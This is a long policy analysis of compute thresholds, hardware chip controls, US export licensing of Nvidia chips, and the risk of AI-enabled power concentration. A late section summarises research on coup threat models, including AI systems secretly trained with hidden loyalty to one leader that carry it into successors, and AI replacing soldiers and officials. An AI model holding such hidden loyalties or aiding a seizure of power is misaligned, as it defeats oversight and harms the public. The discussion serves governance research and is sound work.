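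Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 in 2025. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore required little change from them, while a newcomer would have to develop practices that its competitors already had. But the law also stops a large developer from quietly dropping its framework when competition gets fierce.

This record suggests that large developers prefer rules that are cheap to comply with. It is weaker evidence that they want rules to keep others out, since a company with that aim should have welcomed SB 1047. A threshold could also protect companies more directly if crossing it brought legal benefits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from the one that became law, would free frontier developers from liability for some very serious harms if they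 published safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers whose models were too small to qualify as frontier models would not get this protection.

### Why training compute says less about capability than it did

Fixed compute thresholds have always become outdated as algorithms improve. Three newer changes weaken the link between training compute and capability, even among models from the same year.

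A model can now perform better by using more compute at inference. A developer may let it write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or have it try a problem many times and pick the best result. Twenty times as much reasoning takes roughly twenty times as much inference compute but adds nothing to the training total.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, can make the model much more skilled with little extra compute. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, around 5% of V3's own cost. The score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 39% to 80%, partly because R1 reasons at much greater length. The American laws count reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ total, but a threshold treats all operations alike, and the ones used to train R1 from V3 seem to have been unusually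 productive. The sixfold formula also suits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model generates many attempts and may learn from only some of them.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. A small company that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of a better model's answers would use about 2 × 10²¹ operations, one five-thousandth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the final definitions omit this provision. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, operations used to generate synthetic training data count toward the threshold, but a developer that buys answers from a competitor can hardly know how many operations they took.

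Distillation helps developers that are behind catch up while staying below the threshold. Using more compute for inference, by contrast, favours whoever has the most chips, so a law that covers only training compute may leave out a growing part of the largest developers' advantage.

### Is a rough filter good enough?

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which she wrote when she led research at Cohere, an AI company smaller than the leading laboratories. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to be useful. For example, she points out that Llama 3 8B (2024) outperforms Falcon 180B (2023), which has over twenty times as many parameters.

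The example is less damaging to compute thresholds than it looks. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, training took about 7 × 10²³ operations for Meta's model and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, not the twentieth that its size alone would suggest. That is still a large error for a law that uses compute to measure danger.

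Heim and Koessler defend a more modest role for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They want regulators to use it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine what precautions their developers must take. Unlike a dangerous capability, training compute is predictable, and outsiders can check it to some extent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly calls compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

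Hooker and her opponents disagree less than they seem to. Wrongly including a harmless model wastes some money if crossing the threshold only requires a company to test its model and report the results, but it could ruin a challenger if the company must wait for a licence. The weakness of compute as a proxy for risk is therefore another reason not to require a licence above the threshold.

Dangerous models that fall below the threshold are the harder problem. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters on small, cheap chips. A specialised biological model could also be dangerous at a modest size. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps if officials learn about them in time. California's legislators acknowledged in their law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, but left them to future legislation.

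Hooker suggests using thresholds that change over time, such as one covering the top few per cent of each year's models, and combining compute with other measures of risk. A relative threshold would keep covering the leading developers without anyone having to update it. But a developer could not be sure before training whether it would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors did.

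### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should decide which companies need oversight rather than which models are dangerous. A company's total spending on AI research and development could trigger the regulation, and the duties would then apply to how the company works as a whole.

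A spending test would fit the way developers now use compute, since experiments take more of it than final training runs do. It would also cover companies that combine several medium-sized models into one powerful system, and rich laboratories with no revenue. If set high enough, it would leave small companies alone. Developers would gain nothing by stopping a training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶.

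The American state laws have a revenue test that covers the whole corporate group, and they require large developers to assess risks from using their models internally. But none of the duties apply until a company trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about right, a developer could have billions of dollars in revenue and one of the world's best models without being covered.

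Companies could evade a spending test by moving research into affiliates or classifying it as something else, so regulators would have to audit accounts as well as models. The test would also miss a small group that removes the safeguards from a powerful downloaded model, since doing so may cost only a few thousand dollars. Legislators could keep a separate rule for dangerous capabilities that applies to developers of any size, but then small developers would have to pay for testing, and that fixed cost would weigh more heavily on them than on large developers.

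## Who would control restrictions built into the chips?

Regulators who use compute thresholds or spending tests rely largely on what developers tell them. A hardware-enabled mechanism could collect evidence directly from the chips, or stop the chips from working when their owner breaks a rule. It would also give whoever controls it power over every buyer, often in another country. In most designs, the controller is whoever holds a particular cryptographic key.

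These keys come in pairs. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. Each Nvidia H100 has its own private key, fused into it at the factory, which proves the chip's identity. The chip also checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. The key that signs the firmware gives its holder, Nvidia, far more power because it determines what software every H100 will accept, while the key inside a chip can only authenticate messages from that chip.

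*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already exist, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no new research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. The ratings are based on a review of published work, not hardware tests.

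### Location checks by signal delay

The simplest design relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most

300 km per millisecond × 1 millisecond ÷ 2 = 150 km

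away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to 100 km, and the time the chip spends on signing reduces it further.

A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, while a chip in Johor could answer in about one millisecond. The method might not distinguish Johor from Singapore, but export controls mainly require knowing whether a chip is in China.

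A smuggler could defeat the check by extracting a chip's private key and installing it in a computer near the landmark. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be, but says a large smuggled data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years, and describes the software version as near-term. A version built into tamper-resistant hardware still requires R&D.

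The operator of the landmarks cannot use them to change what a chip does, but it decides which answers look suspicious and who sees the results, and it could falsely report that a customer's chips had gone missing. Physical inspections would be a check on both the operator and the customer. *Export Controls*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds signal checks more cost-effective than inspections and recommends supplementing them with a small number of inspections. Video tours would be cheaper than visits, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that a customer could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

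### Signed reports of what a chip has run

A chip can also sign a report about its software. When it starts, it verifies its firmware, computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint. Someone who knows which keys belong to genuine chips can then confirm that a real H100 is running the expected software. Cloud companies already use such reports to assure customers that nobody has tampered with a rented machine.

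A regulator would want to know more, such as how many operations a training run took or whether the developer ran a required safety test. H100s contain counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner might be able to alter them through the firmware. According to Ansari, the existing secure mode doesn't cover jobs that use several chips together, while a frontier training run may use many thousands. Ansari classifies reports that build on today's commercial technology as near-term. Reliable counting of operations and reports that could withstand tampering by a government with physical access to the chips both require R&D.

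The manufacturer has most of the control because it certifies each chip's key and signs the firmware that writes the reports. It could change what the reports contain by updating the firmware.

### Licences that expire

With a licence system, a chip stops working unless someone keeps giving it permission. In the most detailed design, by James Petrie, the chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip needs. A block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs it together with an allowance of computation. The block checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory, then counts down the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables its piece of circuitry.

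Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this budget is tight once engineers add protection against attackers who manipulate the chip's voltage or measure its power use. A less severe proposal from the research organisation RAND would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance, so a data centre with 100,000 such chips would do the work of 1,000 licensed ones.

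The authority can shut off a customer by not signing the next licence. A thief who stole its private key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely but could not use the key to stop anyone else's. If chips instead obeyed signed shutdown orders, the thief could disable chips around the world. Expiring licences, however, would let an attacker stop every chip that depended on the licensing service by keeping that service offline for long enough.

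Ansari rates both off-switches and remote slowdowns as requiring R&D, and calls remote disablement politically speculative because other countries would object. Leading chip firms might need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, which might then take another four years to spread widely. On that timeline, hardware begun at the end of 2026 would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

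### Rules that can be updated

Petrie and colleagues have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. This design puts a second processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and routes all data going in or out of the AI chip through that processor. The second processor could count operations, record which data a developer used for training, and block a job that broke a rule. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the second processor would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip.

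Because the rules are software, regulators could start with simple reports and later add a limit on training runs without replacing the hardware. This flexibility is attractive because nobody knows what AI rules the world will need in ten years. But a buyer who accepts today's rules also accepts any rules the key holder signs later. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source components so that outsiders can inspect how the processor enforces the rules, though this would not give them a say in changing the rules.

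Ansari again puts this in the R&D category. The proposal states with confidence that some version is feasible, but expects early ones to compromise on security. It is also unclear how much the AI chip would slow down if another processor had to handle all its traffic.

### What the key holder could do

The table lists abuses that each design would allow the holder of the relevant key, or the operator of the landmarks, to commit.

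| Design | Against an ally | Against a rival firm | Against a domestic opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Map its data centres, including military ones | Learn where it is expanding | Find the computers an opposition group uses |
| Signed reports | Learn what software its government runs | Learn the size and timing of its training runs | Identify which models the group runs |
| Expiring licences | Stop its data centres during a trade dispute | Delay a renewal in the middle of a training run | Refuse the group a licence while supporters keep theirs |
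| Updatable rules | Add new conditions after it has bought the chips | Forbid a training method in which the rival leads | Block the models or uses that the group depends on |

The first two designs give an abuser only information, while an expiring licence also gives the abuser a means of doing harm. The licence would be especially powerful against a country that relied on AI agents for much of its work, since losing the chips would be like losing part of its labour force.

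### One government, the manufacturer or several states

If one government held the licensing key, it could act quickly against smugglers or a dangerous training run. Its courts and voters might restrain it at home, but foreign customers would have little protection. US policy on the H200 and the AI Diffusion Rule changed within months of a new president taking office or a trade negotiation, and a licensing key would let such changes affect chips customers had already bought.

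A manufacturer has a commercial reason not to shut off its customers' chips. However, some of Nvidia's largest customers, including Google and Amazon, also design competing chips and would be unlikely to want Nvidia to control their licences. If each designer instead controlled the licences for its own chips, Google would be policing itself. A manufacturer must also obey its government, so giving control to an American company offers foreign buyers only limited protection from the US government unless the law bars that government from demanding a shut-off.

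Several states could share control by each holding a key. A chip might then need signatures from all of them or from a majority. The effect depends on whether the signatures are needed to keep chips running or to shut them down.

Suppose five governments must all sign a weekly licence, and each independently misses one signature in a hundred. The licence then fails in

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

of weeks, or between two and three times a year. Any one government could also stop every chip by refusing to sign. If three signatures are enough, accidental failures happen only about once in 100,000 weeks, but three governments can refuse licences to the other two.

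The five governments could instead let chips run by default and require signatures from all five to shut one down. Each government could then block the others from shutting down its chips. But it could do so even after breaking the agreement, which is a serious problem if the aim is to enforce a treaty.

Shared keys would accomplish little if the manufacturer could still sign new firmware that didn't require them. The states would have to approve firmware updates too, which would delay urgent security repairs. Ansari rates joint control of training runs as speculative. It has no prototype, and its proponents have not decided who would choose the signatories or what would happen if one didn't respond.

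### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring the mildest of these designs. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's sources said the text had changed little when it reached the final package in December.

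An earlier version, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. Commerce could choose periodic audits, declarations by a trusted company that controls the chips, or checks that use signal delay to estimate a chip's location. It could also record where each exported chip is and who uses it.

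The requirements may differ by region and by company. Commerce could accept a periodic declaration from an American cloud firm in Johor but demand location signals from a Malaysian operator nearby. The Malaysian operator already needs a licence that the American firm doesn't. None of the requirements apply to chips inside the United States, so the act would give the US government more information about foreign data centres but no new way to monitor domestic opponents.

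Supporters of strict tracking have reason to be disappointed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who says she has no legal training, compares the committee's version with the original from May 2025. The deadline for basic mechanisms rose from 180 days to a year, and stronger ones might take about four years. Audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler with advance notice could prepare for them. The committee's version required a rule on reporting chips whose location nobody could confirm, but Huizenga's June version says only that Commerce "may include" this duty.

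### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the act and a physicist who used to design chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

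Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, but Nvidia's own products support his case. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can install to monitor their chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes a feature that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The industry association could still be right that nobody has shown such tracking to work worldwide against determined smugglers, but it is much harder to argue that Nvidia cannot build it.

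Nvidia made the software compulsory for some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States on 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive faced questions in Congress about chips that had reached China. The Commerce Department will be able to audit the results, and Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

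Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the world's stock, and fewer than the 140,000 smuggled into China in 2024, by one estimate. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that in early October, less than two months before the change, the company was still calling the diversion of American chips insignificant.

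The new requirement gives control to both the manufacturer and one government. Nvidia writes the software, runs the servers and signs the chips' firmware, and American officials can see the results. The tool went from optional to mandatory for some customers in only a year, without an act of Congress.

### China's suspicions and Nvidia's reply

China's internet regulator accused Nvidia in 2025 of building a backdoor into the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and demanded documents about it. The alleged backdoor would have allowed the chip to be turned off remotely, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the backdoor existed.

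Chinese officials could point to American proposals for such controls. Foster had already said he wanted rules to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. That August, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking, according to Taipei Times (2025). These plans concerned future chips and are not evidence of a switch in the H20, but they made it harder for Nvidia to reassure a buyer who could not inspect the chip's firmware.

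Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be dangerous if hackers learned to use it, because the company's chips run medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI models. It compares the idea to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while still letting officials read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and public trust suffered. Nvidia accepts software that monitors chips with the user's knowledge and consent.

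The argument is strongest against a switch controlled by a single secret key. It is weaker against an openly documented system in which licences expire and several parties hold keys, although that system would still be a valuable target for hackers. Nvidia's distinction between consent and control has also become less clear, because a cloud company that must install Fleet Intelligence to buy chips knows about the software but has little choice about consenting.

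### Can verification be kept separate from shut-off?

Tracking chips is technically easy to separate from controlling them. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes location software that cannot slow a chip down or monitor what it is computing, so a chip moved to China would keep working. Inspectors can also visit a data centre and count the chips without any electronic access to them.

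Keeping them separate is harder, because a location check supplies much of what a location lock would need: a hard-to-forge identity, a connection to a trusted server and a record of where the chip should be. The manufacturer could add the rest in a firmware update. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that regulators could use such information to lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, once suitable mechanisms exist. A software lock would probably be less secure than Petrie's hardware, but it could still stop an ordinary company that depended on Nvidia's updates.

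The Chip Security Act does not clearly prevent the Commerce Department from requiring kill switches. The Center for AI Safety says the act "explicitly forbids" them, but Huizenga's version says only that nothing in it directs the department to require one, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Commerce might therefore try to make a switch a condition of an export licence, though a court could decide that it lacked the authority. An earlier version of the bill ordered officials to study mechanisms that would slow or disable chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

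Political pressure also favours joining the two. If a location check shows that 5,000 chips have been smuggled to China, officials still won't be able to shut them off. Foster already plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before they can connect, and evidence from location checks would probably help him argue for it.

A foreign buyer could get better protection from a statute that banned remote shut-off, firmware that independent experts could inspect, and a right to refuse updates without losing support. Even then, verification would give the United States some leverage. If some of a country's chips went missing, it could keep using the rest, but the United States could refuse to license its next order.

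## What do the controls do to the balance of power inside the United States?

The power to block chip sales abroad also matters at home. Congress wrote the export law, but officials who answer to the president decide who gets a licence, and chip companies can gain or lose billions of dollars from their decisions. Depending on how officials use this authority, it could give the public some say over a few very rich companies, or give the president power over them that neither Congress nor the courts can easily limit.

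### How much discretion does the law allow?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) largely lets the executive branch decide which goods need a licence and who should get one. In January 2026, BIS changed the prospects of every Chinese buyer without a vote in Congress by moving the H200 to case-by-case review.

Officials can also impose controls through private "is informed" letters, which bind only the companies that receive them. In August 2022 the government used one to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence, with immediate effect, to export A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The public learned of this from Nvidia's report to investors, according to Mondaq's *Recent Actions By Commerce Department Reiterates Increased Enforcement Of Export Restrictions*. WilmerHale notes that the November 2026 rule adds a new "is informed" provision. Officials can use these letters to stop a suspicious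 shipment immediately, but they can also use them to treat two competitors differently without anyone else knowing.

The courts offer companies little protection. The Administrative Procedure Act makes most federal agencies ask for public comments before they issue a rule, and it lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions. ECRA exempts most export control decisions from both provisions. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but that is much harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable. The Chinese textile company Changji Esquel sued after BIS put it on the Entity List, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing.

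A court could hear the claim that BIS has no authority over chip rentals, but someone would have to sue, and a company that needs a BIS licence for its next shipment has good reason not to.

Licence records are normally confidential, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* explains. But the Commerce Department must give them to the chair or the senior minority member of the relevant congressional committee on request. Congressman Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats in the minority at the time, used this provision to demand information about the administration's plan to approve sales of advanced chips to China, according to Meeks's office.

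### The H200 licences

The administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this for months, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The president announced that the US government would receive 25%, as ArcaMax reported. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD had already agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from weaker chips sold in China.

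These payments are legally questionable. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application. The government may be able to collect the money as an import tariff instead, since the H200s have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. If 879,000 chips sold for $25,000 each and the 25% applied to the full price, the government would get about $5.5 billion. The president could not lawfully spend this money without Congress's approval, but the revenue gives his administration a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on national security grounds.

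The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Both companies' chips are at least as fast as an H100, so the approvals covered at least 879,000 H100-equivalents. That is about as much compute as Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

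None of these chips had shipped by May. In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. The approvals have therefore hardly changed the amount of compute in China. But officials had authorised nearly doubling China's legal supply of compute, and the public learned the scale six months later.

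When Commerce approved the chips, only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military, and its 150,000 chips were 17% of the total. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from a conservative site that is otherwise very critical of the approvals, reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June. Including their 75,000, 43,000 and 4,000 chips raises the share to 31%. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for listed companies. Even at 17%, it is hard to see why Commerce approved so many chips for a company that another department had already labelled a military risk.

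The Commerce Department responds that it followed the January 2026 rule, which added significant national security requirements. Nvidia told Reuters that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

Much depends on whether officials checked what the companies told them. RedState quotes the committee's finding that every application described the risk of diversion as "low", which applicants have an obvious reason to write. Lau and colleagues report that a New York Times investigation found that some of the roughly two dozen approved buyers and server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew about those ties and imposed conditions or missed them, because the reasoning behind each licence is confidential.

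### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that BIS blacklisted in November 2026, raises similar questions about enforcement. It began as the overseas unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. It bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and allegedly rented them to Chinese companies or sent them on to China, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, a summary of an October 2025 New York Times investigation. Nvidia denied at the time that Megaspeed had ties to China. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls.

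American authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and the following month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation. The two departments gave this account in a joint statement, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). In an October 2025 letter, Senator Tom Cotton pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the company (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025). BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List thirteen months later.

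The New York Times reported that Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that Commerce then handed it to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes, so a serious case would normally end up there, and the order of events does not show that Nvidia got the case taken away from Commerce. Democrats in Congress have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the investigation.

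The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is harder to explain. Listing a company requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that it poses a significant risk, a much lower standard than prosecutors must meet for a conviction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported the listing for months, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the listing to avoid an escalation with China.

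Some evidence supports the president's explanation. Commerce added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It also held off adding the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory manufacturer CXMT. This looks more like a general pause during trade diplomacy than a favour to one of Nvidia's customers. The pause ended about two weeks after the case became front-page news. A president may legally weigh foreign policy in this way, but companies, allies and Congress could not tell whether BIS had spared a suspected smuggler for lack of evidence or because of a negotiation.

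### The president and Nvidia's board

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 amid questions about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless. Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back. It unanimously reinstated him six days later, after the president and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors.

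The president has been open about his role in Jensen Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's CEO. "I convinced them," he told CNBC (TheWrap, *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*). He also said the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Action News Jax, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Administration officials had spent the weekend planning the effort (CBS News, *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). Nvidia said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had convinced it that Huang posed no national security risk. But federal authorities were still investigating Nvidia's business practices when the government gave this reassurance (Mollman, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

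The directors had commercial reasons to agree. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang left, and its shares rose 31% on the day he came back. No public evidence shows that the president threatened the company's export licences or promised it anything. He may not have needed to, because his administration licenses Nvidia's sales to China and many other countries. A board that needs those licences will find it hard to treat a call from the president as only advice.

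Nvidia also influences the government. In 2025, according to Eastland, it led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before anyone could sell them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million on the campaign. The company and the administration depend on each other, and Congress can find it hard to overrule them when they agree.

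Departments within the executive branch do not always agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement of the rule on rented chips, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called the wording unprecedented and a possible sign that coordination between departments had broken down.

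One could see this as the White House taking over a legal power that Congress expects Commerce to exercise. The National Security Council works directly for the president, and its staff rarely testify in Congress. One could also see it as rival departments checking each other, since the Treasury seems to have forced a tougher policy on a reluctant Commerce Department. Bessent's public complaints about Megaspeed fit the second interpretation better. This check works only as long as the president lets his secretaries disagree, because he decides which of them wins.

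### Would fewer AI projects make a seizure of power easier?

The influence and favours described so far existed long before AI. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could also remove a check on power, which would be much worse. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The Davidson paper argues that AI could end this dependence once it surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

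A head of state could then replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to him and to build the same loyalty into their successors. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover. The group might not need to outmatch the whole state, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

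Chips matter most when one group has exclusive access to the best systems. A developer with far more compute than anyone else could run millions of copies of a system that its competitors could not match. If those copies did AI research, the developer's lead could grow. Davidson and colleagues think the risk is significantly higher if only one project is developing frontier AI, although they consider it serious even with several.

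This is less obvious than it sounds, because more projects also mean more people who could attempt a coup. If there are *n* projects, each with a small probability *p* that its leaders try to seize power and a probability *s* that an attempt succeeds, then roughly

chance of a successful seizure = n × p × s

Suppose *p* is 1%. With one project and an even chance of success, the risk is 0.5%. With five projects, it falls to 0.25% if rivals reduce the chance of success to 5%, but rises to 0.75% if they reduce it only to 15%. Five projects are safer than one only if competition cuts each plotter's chance of success by more than a factor of five.

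That seems plausible when the projects are about equally strong, since each could detect and resist what the others did. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the largest of the five leading American developers had less than three times the compute of the smallest at the end of 2025. It is less plausible if one project is years ahead, or if all five buy their chips from a company that does what the president asks.

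The numbers also leave out the government. A president who controlled the only project would have both AI and an army, whereas a president facing five companies would need most of them to cooperate or not interfere. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would want to seize power. The whole argument will seem much less urgent to anyone who thinks *p* is close to zero in the United States or doubts that AI will soon replace soldiers and officials.

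### Which compute policies concentrate power?

A single national AI project would concentrate power the most. If the government pooled the chips that the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, the project would have about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI had alone. It would have no domestic rival to race against, and it might be easier to secure than five companies. Davidson and colleagues accept that such benefits could justify centralisation, but they recommend avoiding it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They also want any plan for such a project to include safeguards against a coup.

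The GAIN AI Act would have concentrated compute in the United States, but its effect on how American companies share that compute is unclear. In a shortage, giving American buyers first claim would have moved chips from Chinese developers to American ones, and the five hyperscalers could have afforded most of them. Small American companies might still have benefited, because they would not have had to bid against Alibaba. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, makes this argument for a similar policy that, according to MeriTalk, he wants to let American and allied companies get the best chips without competing with Chinese buyers.

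While concentrating compute, it would also have spread political power. The president would have had less of that power, because a statute rather than a licensing official would have decided who came first. This may help explain why the White House opposed it.

The November rule also favours incumbents, though less visibly. Its exemption for American-owned data centres helps the cloud companies that already own most of the world's AI compute. Licences built into the chips would give whoever issued them even more leverage, including over American developers. Export law does not let the president ration chips among companies at home, but the Defense Production Act might, since it lets him put some orders ahead of others for national defence.

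Davidson and colleagues recommend other policies to keep power from concentrating. They want the military to buy AI from several providers, so that hidden loyalties in one company's systems could not spread through the armed forces. They would also forbid any one person to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and have developers share their most capable systems with several independent institutions. For example, if the White House had thousands of AI lawyers looking for gaps in the Constitution, Congress would need its own to find those gaps in time to close them.

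Sharing access to AI systems requires chips to run them on. A public computing centre would help only if the president could not switch it off, so Congress would have to fund it separately or place it under independent management. A second large supplier of AI chips would also help. Google, Amazon and AMD already reduce the damage a compliant Nvidia could do, although most of them depend on TSMC to make their chips.

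### Chip control as a public check on companies

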